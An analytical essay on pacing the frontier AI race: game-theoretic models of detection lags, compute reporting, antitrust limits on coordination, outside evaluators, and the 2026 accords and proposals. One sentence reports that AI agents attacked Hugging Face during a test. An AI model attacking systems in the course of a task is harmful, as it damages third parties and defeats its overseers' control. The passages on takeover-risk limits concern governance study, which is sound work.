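The Soviet and American governments kept adjusting their forces as they learned about each other, and AI developers can adjust their pace in the same way. A developer's gain from speeding up therefore depends on the detection lag, which is the time before its rivals learn of the change.

Two 2026 papers by the economists Fudenberg and Koh come closest to formally analyzing whether reporting could slow a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the outcome depends on how soon a developer learns that its rival has sped up, while in *Racing to Ruin* it depends on how soon a developer learns that its rival has stopped.

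### A race against the speed of safety work

In the first paper, two developers choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A developer's capability, A, grows with its speed. Safety work advances at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1, that neither developer can change. There is no danger while the more capable developer is level with safety work or behind it. Once it gets ahead, both developers face a hazard rate, λ, the probability per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Pacing means that both develop at speed g, the fastest safe speed.

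Before any disaster, each developer earns profit at the rate

profit = exp(αA_own − βA_rival)

With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, a developer that raises its capability by 0.1 increases its own profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model.

Developers also value later profits less than earlier ones, at a discount rate r. If a profit starts at 1, grows at rate x and ends with a disaster at rate λ, its total expected value is 1/(r + λ − x). This gives the value of each course for two developers that start level with each other and with safety work:

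both pace forever: 1/(r − g(α − β))

both race forever: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

The second formula assumes that the hazard rate stays the same however far capability gets ahead of safety work. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard rate that grows with this gap. In that case they use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

### When the danger is large enough for pacing

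Suppose that both developers pace for a short time, Δ, when they would otherwise have raced. Each ends up with (1 − g)Δ less capability than it would have had, which lowers its later profits by a fraction (α − β)(1 − g)Δ. Each also avoids a disaster risk of λΔ. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

A developer that slows down alone loses more, because its rival's capability keeps growing at full speed. If it is slightly ahead, so that its own pace determines the danger, it gives up a fraction α(1 − g)Δ of its later profits to avoid the same risk. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if

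λ > (1 − g)α

These two cutoffs divide the possible hazard rates into three regions. An outcome is stable here if neither developer could do better by changing its own strategy.

| Hazard rate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The middle region is an assurance problem, so neither developer wants to pace against a rival that keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this region in which one developer starts 0.1 ahead. The leader gets 0.340 if it paces until its rival catches up and both then race. It gets slightly more, 0.345, if it races from the start, so it races.

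Pacing also depends on where the developers start. If capability is already far ahead of safety work, the leader keeps racing even when its rival would be willing to pace, because waiting for safety work to catch up would be slow and dangerous. Agreeing to pace is therefore easier early in a race than late.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because developers give up less by keeping to its speed. In the example, with a hazard rate of 0.75, racing is the only outcome if g is 0.2, both racing and pacing are possible if g is 0.5, and pacing is the only outcome if g is 0.7. A higher hazard rate also favours pacing. Greater patience can too, because patient developers give more weight to dangers that grow later in the race.

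### How much a developer gains before anyone notices

So far each developer has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a developer keeps a model in-house for a time L before deploying it. The rival learns of the model only at deployment, which is also when profits and danger begin. A developer that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap.

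Each developer paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing, and otherwise races forever. In the middle region, the threat of that response keeps the developers pacing. Whether the threat is strong enough depends on how long a developer takes to notice that its rival has sped up.

The following example is an added illustration and does not come from the paper. It keeps α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, sets r at 3, and uses a constant hazard rate of 0.75. If both developers pace forever, each gets

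1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400

If one races and its rival never notices, its profit grows at rate α − βg = 1.5, and it gets 1/(3 + 0.75 − 1.5) = 0.444. If the rival notices immediately, both race from the start and it gets 1/(3 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.364. With a lag of L, the payoff lies between these values:

racing secretly: 0.444 − 0.081 × exp(−2.25L)

The 0.081 is the difference between never being noticed and being noticed at once. The exponential shrinks as L grows, because a response that comes later does less to reduce the total. Pacing is stable as long as racing secretly is worth no more than 0.400, so the longest lag that still permits it, L*, satisfies

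exp(−2.25L*) = 0.55, which gives L* ≈ 0.27

At that lag, the secret racer leads by 0.13 when its rival notices. From then until the race ends, its profit is 14% higher than if the two were level. This gain is just large enough to offset the danger of racing.

The longest permissible lag depends strongly on the hazard rate. The table uses the same formula with the other numbers unchanged.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
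|---|---|
| 0.4 | None, however short |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Any lag |

In the first row, racing is worth more than pacing even if the rival responds at once. In the last row, a developer would get only 0.385 by racing even if its rival never noticed. Faster detection changes the outcome only between these extremes, where the danger is serious but not so serious that developers would hold back anyway.

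Safety work can partly substitute for fast detection. At a hazard rate of 0.75, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the longest permissible lag from 0.27 to 0.83. A government that couldn't make developers more open might achieve as much by speeding up safety research, at least in this example.

A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the version with a lag, racing by both developers is always a stable outcome too, even at a high hazard rate. When two developers are level and one keeps racing, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone and would only lose profit. Something other than fast information has to get them to start pacing.

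### When rivals need to know that a developer has stopped

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was very hard to enforce such an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* opens with this exchange and examines why developers that want to stop together may still fail to.

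Here each developer races at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from developing new technology and disappears once both have stopped. Both then keep earning from what they have already built. If only one stops, the danger continues, and the developer that stopped sees its profit shrink as the other advances.

With instant detection, the developers stop no later than the point where the hazard rate equals the rate at which a little more development would raise a developer's profits. At that point, a developer can stop knowing that its rival will see this and also prefer to stop. The developers may still go further than a monopolist would have.

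Delay makes stopping first more costly. The paper assumes that a rival notices at rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. Profits have the same form as before, and the hazard rate is constant and higher than α, which means the developers have already reached the point where each would stop if it knew the other had. For each unit of current profit, a developer's expected payoff is:

both race forever: 1/(r + λ − α + β)

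both stop now: 1/r

stop first: (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω)

The last formula combines the profit the first developer earns while it waits with the 1/r it gets once its rival notices and stops. Stopping first is exactly as good as racing forever when the first and third payoffs are equal. Multiplying out and cancelling gives the threshold

ω = rα/(λ − α + β)

For its main example, the paper sets r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The threshold is then 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means an average detection lag of 15 time units. If detection is slower than this, it is a stable outcome for both developers to race until disaster, though stopping together is also possible. If detection is faster, both developers eventually stop in every stable outcome.

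A lag of 15 units is long when disaster takes 1 unit to arrive on average. At the threshold, news of the stop reaches the rival before a disaster once in 16 times. Stopping is still worthwhile because both stopping is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.18. A less patient developer would value the safe future less and need faster news. With r at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the threshold rises to 1/3, an average lag of 3 units.

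Even above the threshold, the developers may keep racing for a while, because each would rather stop second. In the example with ω = 1, the first to stop gets 4.7, while a developer whose rival has already stopped gets 6.9 by racing until the rival finds out. At ω = 100, these payoffs are 9.88 and 9.95, so neither developer gains much by waiting for the other to stop. In the paper, the expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection lag.

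### When faster detection destroys trust-based cooperation

So far, the developers have known that their rival wants to stop if they do. *Racing to Ruin* then adds the possibility that the rival will never stop, whatever anyone else does. The paper calls such a developer "crazy" and one that follows its own interests "rational". A company would behave like the crazy type if it didn't believe in the danger or if it valued winning above everything else.

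Two rational developers can cooperate either by both stopping on an agreed date or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first easier and stopping on an agreed date harder.

In the example, a developer that stops gets 0.74 if its rival never stops, compared with 1.18 from racing, so it risks losing 0.44. The developer weighs this loss against what it gains by stopping if its rival is rational. Let the odds that the rival is rational be 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%.

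A developer that has agreed to stop today can break the agreement and keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When detection is slow (ω = 0.3), waiting for proof gives it only 4.4 if the rival is rational, compared with 10 from stopping as agreed. Weighted by 0.09, that loss of 5.6 comes to 0.50, more than the 0.44 it risks by stopping, so it keeps the agreement. At ω = 1, proof comes sooner and the developer would lose only 3.1 by waiting. The weighted loss is then just 0.28, so it waits. Its rival reasons the same way, so both keep racing and neither gets proof.

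Much faster detection allows the other kind of cooperation. At ω = 5, a developer that stops first gets 8.0 if its rival is rational, 6.9 more than it would get from racing. Multiplying that gain by 0.09 gives 0.62, so stopping first is now worth the risk.

At these odds, the agreement to stop together fails once ω exceeds about 0.43, which means an average lag below about 2.3 units. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when ω exceeds about 1.79, a lag below about 0.56 units. Between these values, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. An authority would therefore make things worse by cutting the lag from 3 units to 1, but would help by cutting it to 0.2.

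With the paper's parameters, this damage occurs only when a developer believes the probability that its rival is rational is between roughly 7% and 12% (odds of about 0.074 to 0.132). The next table applies the paper's formulas to other beliefs. Its percentages are upper limits on the probability that two developers who are in fact both rational race forever.

| Believed probability that the rival is rational | ω = 0.3 | ω = 1 | ω = 5 | Instant detection |
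|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Always race | Always race | Always race | Always race |
| 8% | May stop or race | Always race | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | May stop or race | 25% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 12% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

In the top row, trust is so low that detection does not help at any speed. In the bottom two rows, faster detection reduces the greatest possible risk and never rules out cooperation. In the second row, cooperation may return only partly, since even instant detection leaves a limit of 30%.

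It is hard to say whether real developers trust each other more than this. Hassabis and Amodei both spoke in favour of a joint pause, but a developer that had no intention of stopping might say the same to get its rivals to stop. A compute report doesn't resolve this either, because it describes a training run and not what the developer would do if others paused. An actual pause would be better evidence if rivals could see it and it lasted long enough to put the developer at a disadvantage.

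### More developers and mistaken alarms

Both papers study only two developers, whereas about a dozen have trained models above the European threshold. According to *Racing to Ruin*, the result for instant detection extends to larger groups because each developer that stops knows that all the others will see it stop. Delays and distrust are harder to overcome in a larger group. If eleven rivals each notice a stop independently at the same rate, the average wait until the last one notices is about three times as long as with a single rival. If a developer is 90% confident in each rival separately, it can be only 31% confident in all eleven.

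Larger groups may also race harder. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies increases both the industry's total speed and the risk of disaster once someone succeeds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts numbers on the effect:

| Racing developers | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
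|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These are scenarios, not forecasts. The calibration assumes that three racing developers spend half their compute on research, and that every developer spends 5% on safety throughout. Still, the scenarios give a reason to doubt that a lag short enough for two developers would also be short enough for twelve.

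The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's models know the hazard rate and agree on it. Suppose instead that, in the illustration above, one developer believes the rate is 0.75 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second developer expects a payoff of 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races even if its rival would respond at once. Faster reports on training runs would not change that decision, but evidence about how dangerous the AI models are, such as an incident report, might.

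Fudenberg and Koh count only a disaster's effect on the developers' profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about harm to the rest of society, so their results are somewhat pessimistic for companies whose leaders take that harm seriously.

The rival also gets much clearer information in the models than a compute report would provide. In the first model, it sees capability exactly, though late. A compute report could miss racing altogether, because a developer can race without its compute figure rising, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. False alarms are dangerous too, because developers in the models respond to any sign of cheating by racing forever. If a monthly figure had a 2% chance of making an honest developer look like a racer, two honest developers would have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Real developers would probably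 investigate before responding, or respond more mildly, but either would weaken the threat that keeps them pacing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival eventually receives conclusive proof that a developer has stopped. Compute reports are poor evidence of that, because a period without them could also mean that the developer is preparing its next run or has moved its compute to work that doesn't have to be reported. To supply the proof, an authority would have to confirm that the developer was not doing such work, which requires much more checking than verifying the size of a declared run.

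### Risks that persist and clocks without units

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a model that is ahead of safety work remains dangerous during a pause, while *Racing to Ruin* assumes that danger ends when both developers stop. The July version of *Racing to Ruin* also considers the case where danger persists. Stopping would then prevent only further increases in the hazard, so a severe but constant hazard would give developers no reason to stop. The 1/15 threshold assumes a constant hazard. If that hazard persisted after development ended, a developer would want to continue even after learning that its rival had stopped, and detection at any speed would be useless.

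Developers also rarely stop permanently. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and resumed it within weeks. According to the July version, if developers can restart, the threat of resuming the race might support an earlier stop or sustain a longer race. The first paper seems the better guide to temporary pauses, because in it developers can change speed at any time.

That first paper, however, assumes that a hidden AI system produces neither profit nor danger until the developer deploys it. Neither assumption is quite true of frontier AI. Systems can do harm before deployment, as when agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Danger that comes before profit should make secret racing less attractive. But a developer can also use a hidden system to speed up its research, which would give it a larger lead by the time anyone noticed. The paper's model doesn't show which effect is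 stronger.

The illustration's time units also don't correspond to months or years. If one unit is a year, the longest permissible lag is 97 days, slightly more than the three months between California's reports on internal use. But the illustration's discount rate of 3 would then mean that the developer values a dollar of profit a year from now at 5 cents. With a more ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, one unit is 30 years and the longest permissible lag is 8 years. The hazard would then be 2.5% a year, and profits would grow by only about 3% a year when both developers race, which also hardly resembles frontier AI.

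An authority therefore can't use these papers to choose between monthly and quarterly reporting. That choice would require estimates of how fast a developer's profit grows with its lead, how dangerous its models are and how heavily it discounts the future. The papers are more useful for identifying whose knowledge matters.

### Why a confidential report leaves the lag unchanged

If a developer reports a large run to an authority that keeps the report confidential, its rivals still learn of the run only from the model's release or some other clue, so the lag, L, stays the same.

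Suppose that in the illustration rivals normally notice after 0.5 units. Secret racing is then worth 0.418, more than the 0.400 from pacing, so pacing is not stable. A confidential report that reaches the authority after 0.1 units changes neither number. If the authority passes the information on and rivals have it after 0.2 units, secret racing is worth only 0.393, and pacing becomes stable. The developer can still deploy its model and begin to profit at the same time as before, but its rival starts responding earlier.

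Developers must also expect the authority to pass the information on. The threat of disclosure has to discourage secret racing before it starts, so an authority that decides case by case whether to tell anyone will have less effect than one that follows a published rule. A leak after a developer has built its lead would come too late to deter it, and could start the race the authority wanted to prevent.

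Under such a rule, an authority could tell all developers at once if one of them had exceeded an agreed pace, which would avoid the long wait for the last of many rivals to notice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay in a similar way. In either case, rivals would have to trust whoever informed them, and they would learn about capability only as accurately as that party could measure it.

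Alternatively, the authority could keep the report confidential and respond itself. With the lag of 0.5 units, a secret racer gains 0.018 over pacing, or a little under 5% of what pacing is worth. A 5% penalty would remove that gain if the developer were certain to incur it, and a 10% penalty would remove it if the chance were one in two. Rivals wouldn't need to see the report, but they would need to believe that the authority was reading it and would act.

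## Turning separate reports into a coordinated slowdown

Before one developer's compute report can lead its rivals to slow down too, an authority has to compare it with other developers' reports, and then either share information with the rivals or act on what it knows. The table shows who could take each step in December 2026.

| Step | Who can take it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports of large runs | European Commission, above 10^25 FLOP | A federal duty in the United States |
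| Compare developers | European Commission, which can demand compute figures and training times | One method of counting, and figures for research and internal use |
| Tell rivals | European Commission, through its public list of models | A deadline for updating the list, and any information about pace |
| Respond to a developer that moves too fast | Nobody, unless the model itself poses a serious risk | A permitted pace, and the power to enforce it |

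The gap in the last row is the hardest to fill. No law defines what pace of development is too fast, so an official who had every developer's figures still couldn't say that one of them had broken a limit. Developers that wanted to slow down together would first have to agree on what counts as slowing down.

An older scheme avoids this difficulty by basing pauses on failed tests, which are direct evidence of danger, whereas a large training run is at most a reason to test. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work if a model fails. Rivals would hear of the failure and pause related work, and all would resume only once they had adequate safeguards.

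### Publishing figures, sending a signal or setting a cap

If an authority published each developer's figure, rivals would know who had sped up and could respond to that company alone. They would also learn how close the race was, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model can lead them to drop precautions. And the figures would expose training plans that companies treat as trade secrets.

Publishing only a total would protect the secrets but reveal very little. Suppose twelve developers each use 10 units of compute a month. If one of them doubles its use, the total rises from 120 to 130, and nobody could tell this 8% increase from ordinary growth at several companies. But with only two developers, each could work out the other's use by subtracting its own from the total.

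A yes-or-no signal would be more useful. Each month the authority would announce either that no developer had exceeded the agreed pace or that at least one had. The value of an all-clear depends on how often the authority would catch a developer that was racing. Suppose a developer thinks it 60% likely that its rival is pacing, and the authority never raises a false alarm. If the authority catches racing 80% of the time, an all-clear raises the developer's confidence to

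0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88%

This is well above the two-thirds that pacing required in the opening section's assurance problem. If the authority catches racing only 20% of the time, confidence rises only to 65%, so the developer still races. An authority that sees only the size of final training runs is probably closer to the 20% case, since a developer can also speed up through experiments and internal use.

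An announcement from the authority that someone had exceeded the pace would be harder to handle. Every developer would know that it had a racing rival but not which one, and all of them might speed up. The authority could first give the offender a few weeks to slow down, but that would lengthen the detection lag and so make secret racing more attractive.

With a cap, the authority itself responds, and rivals only need to believe that it will. A cap can therefore work even in a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance makes no difference. But a fixed cap on training compute would become less restrictive over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third every year, then after two years a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would match the performance that initially took 4.5 × 10^26. The authority would have to keep lowering the cap or limit something other than training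 compute.

### Published prices in Denmark and Chile

Economists have used prices to study how official information affects competitors. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to collect and publish the prices that individual producers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, for two grades in three regions. Until then, producers had given customers discounts that competitors couldn't see. The authority hoped that publishing the prices would make the market more competitive.

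Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for these grades instead rose by 15 to 20% within a year. They concluded that neither an economic upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. They think publication exposed the secret discounts. Once a producer expected its competitors to notice a price cut and respond, it had less to gain from cutting. The evidence is mainly a comparison of prices before and after publication, so other causes remain possible, but the increase was large and the opposite of what the authority wanted.

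In 2012, Chile's government began requiring petrol stations to post their prices on a public website, starting in some areas before others. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations already covered with those not yet covered. Disclosure raised margins by roughly 10% on average. The increase was smallest where drivers searched most actively for prices, presumably because expensive stations there lost more customers.

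Both cases support the argument about detection lags. The governments shortened the time a seller could undercut its competitors unnoticed, and competition weakened, apparently without the sellers having to meet or sign anything.

AI developers would find it harder to coordinate on pace than these sellers did on price. A price is a single number, while a developer's pace depends on its compute, its methods and how it uses its own models. A petrol station can cancel out a competitor's price cut by matching it within a day, but a developer that secretly gains a lead of several months may keep it. Sellers also profit from higher prices whatever they believe, whereas developers gain from slowing down only if they think racing is dangerous enough.

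### How competition law treats an agreed pace

Competition law is meant to prevent the kind of coordination that the Danish authority seems to have caused by accident. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The EU's equivalent, Article 101 of its main treaty, lists agreements that limit "technical development" among its examples of what is prohibited.

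In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI developers to build more slowly would look similar in form, but it would hold back a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protected it.

Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members could refuse to bid competitively because such bidding would lead to unsafe structures. The court left it to Congress to decide whether competition in an industry does more harm than good.

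Exchanging information can also be illegal, even if the companies never agree on a price or a pace. In 1992 the Commission prohibited a scheme that gave tractor makers in Britain detailed figures on one another's sales, drawn from official vehicle registrations. It objected mainly to recent figures for individual companies, and much less to industry totals and old data. Pacing needs the kind of data the Commission objected to, because recent information about individual developers does most to discourage secret racing. Plans for future training runs would be especially sensitive, since a company that knows its rivals' plans has less reason to hurry.

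A legal duty to report avoids much of this problem, because a developer that files a report with an authority hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. US law also generally allows a company to watch its competitors and adjust its conduct, provided they haven't agreed to act together. If a statute required an authority to issue a monthly all-clear, each developer could respond to it separately. A legal cap would be simpler still, because developers would be obeying the government.

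In 2026, developers discussed slowing down without such a statute. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit over the alleged coordination, which the plaintiffs say could harm paying subscribers. The suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing training schedules, whether or not they reached an agreement.

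Antitrust officials have offered developers little beyond what existing law allows. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that current law leaves enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. The department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a planned collaboration.

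The nearest precedent is a 2014 statement by the two agencies that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It covered technical matters such as attack signatures. Mondaq points out that this does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether an agreed slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

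In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Suspicion is reasonable because a private agreement to slow down could also protect the signatories' profits. If a government set the pace itself, it would not have to trust the companies' motives as much, and the companies would need no exemption to comply.

### What employees, executives and researchers proposed

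Employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counts 1,224 signatories from these companies and stresses that the letter does not call for a slowdown now. The signatories argued that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the assurance problem.

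Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace development. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

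On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO proposed principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants developers to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Authorities could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and authorities could extend the wait.

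The wait targets AI systems that help build their own successors. If a developer took four months to build each model and depended entirely on the previous one, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several stricter rules. As a stopgap, the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. A more lasting rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Publication would remove most of the incentive to pass off capability research as safety work, because competitors would get the results too.

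These shares would severely restrict capabilities research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025. If nearly all of that went into capabilities, the rule would cut capabilities compute about tenfold. AI Futures Project expects some safety research to improve capabilities anyway and treats this as equivalent to another 5% of compute, which would make the cut closer to fivefold.

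Its other suggestions are to bar companies from using any model in AI research until nine months after its training ended, and to limit the risk each company may run. In its example of a risk limit, three companies each run an average 1% risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover. Over 18 months, the combined risk would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

AI Futures Project calls this limit enormously high, but its example assumes the risk would be 75% without the rule. It also warns that companies would press the assessors to report low risks, and that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked.

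| Proposed rule | What the authority would have to check |
|---|---|
| All compute goes to outside customers | That the company does no frontier training or research |
| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company divides all its compute |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, or nine months | When training ended, and which models researchers use |
| A limit on risk | Outside estimates of the danger from each company's work |

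A notice that a training run has passed 10^26 FLOP would supply almost none of this information. Reports come closest to supporting the waiting rules, because they could easily include the date training ended. But an official would still need to know which model a company's researchers were using the following week.

### Objections to the proposals

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, and that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. The objection about small models has limited force because Amodei's proposal applies to companies at or near the frontier. The objection about fixed costs is harder to answer, since a new company trying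 to reach the frontier would face the same costs with less revenue to cover them.

Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, raises another objection in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. He points out that Amodei would block models above certain capability levels but concedes that ways to measure those levels are still in development. Until they exist, Desai says, nobody can enforce the threshold. A rule based on a date or on shares of compute avoids this problem, which may be why AI Futures Project thinks the government could start pacing with little preparation and add capability measures later. But such rules are cruder. A constant division of compute would cause most of its delay while models are relatively weak, when extra time is least useful.

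The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a reluctant developer couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy. Rivals could then read reassuring reports without learning how carefully a company works, unless someone inside the company checked the reports.

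### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began to provide such a check in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see more than the public does and publish their conclusions.

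This arrangement could reassure rivals without revealing a company's training plan. METR might confirm, for instance, that the company had kept to a promised waiting period. It could also notice research and internal use that a compute report leaves out.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without the architecture, they may have to check a compute figure from chip records alone, because the usual formula requires the number of active parameters. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

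Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The objection about authority is the most serious for pacing, because a company that decided to race could end the arrangement. Rivals would probably take this as a warning, but it might come only when the company was ready to pull ahead. A law could make the access permanent, as Amodei now proposes, and let a government agency choose or license the evaluators.

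An evaluator that worked inside several companies would have to be careful about what it passed between them. If it told one developer about another's schedule, the companies could face the same antitrust questions as if they had exchanged the information directly.

### What was in place by early December 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord created no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The companies also agreed to meet regularly about standards.

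None of these four layers limits speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply and still be hard to compare. The Accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies could use the regular meetings to discuss pace, but a voluntary accord does not exempt them from antitrust law.

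Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. Mynavi News reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait after a frontier model finishes training before using it in research to make the next generation more capable. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require, and about a twentieth of the nine months that AI Futures Project suggests.

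The delay is a case of restraint, and it puts Anthropic at a disadvantage if competitors keep training. But Anthropic chose it alone and without a reporting duty. On the day Amodei published his principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Two days later, Ya Libnan still described the results of the September appeals as "no new laws, no real enforcement."

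The new Democratic-controlled Congress may take up the subject. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill but could meet resistance from the White House.

### When the rivals are in different countries

A national authority can promise to keep a company's report secret and can punish the company for lying, but rival states have no authority above them that can do either, so each must let the other inspect it directly. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but can help an enemy attack if it reveals too much.

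They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Inspectors searching Iraq for banned weapons could also learn how the regime protected itself. Agreements are easier when outsiders can count something without learning much else. A 1972 US–Soviet agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count without revealing how well the missiles worked.

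An invented example shows how the trade-off can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to each state. Cheating brings a further 4 if it goes unnoticed and costs 6 if the other side discovers it, so cheating doesn't pay if the chance of discovery, q, satisfies

4(1 − q) ≤ 6q, that is, q ≥ 40%

Satellite pictures of data centres might give a 20% chance of discovery and expose secrets worth 0.5. That exposure is acceptable, but the chance of discovery is too low. Inspectors with access to chip records might give a 60% chance but expose secrets worth 3, which is more than the agreement is worth. Neither method makes an agreement possible. If new technology gave the same 60% chance while exposing secrets worth only 1, both states would benefit from signing.

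Training reports are very hard to verify without exposing sensitive information. A statement of total compute would reveal fairly little, but it couldn't prove that a state had no other runs. To check that, foreign inspectors would need to know where the chips are, how they have been used and which models exist only inside companies or military agencies. The inspectors might also learn how efficiently a country trains its models, or find weaknesses that would help someone steal the models or sabotage a data centre. Chips that could prove how much computation they had done without revealing anything else would ease this trade-off, but they are not ready.

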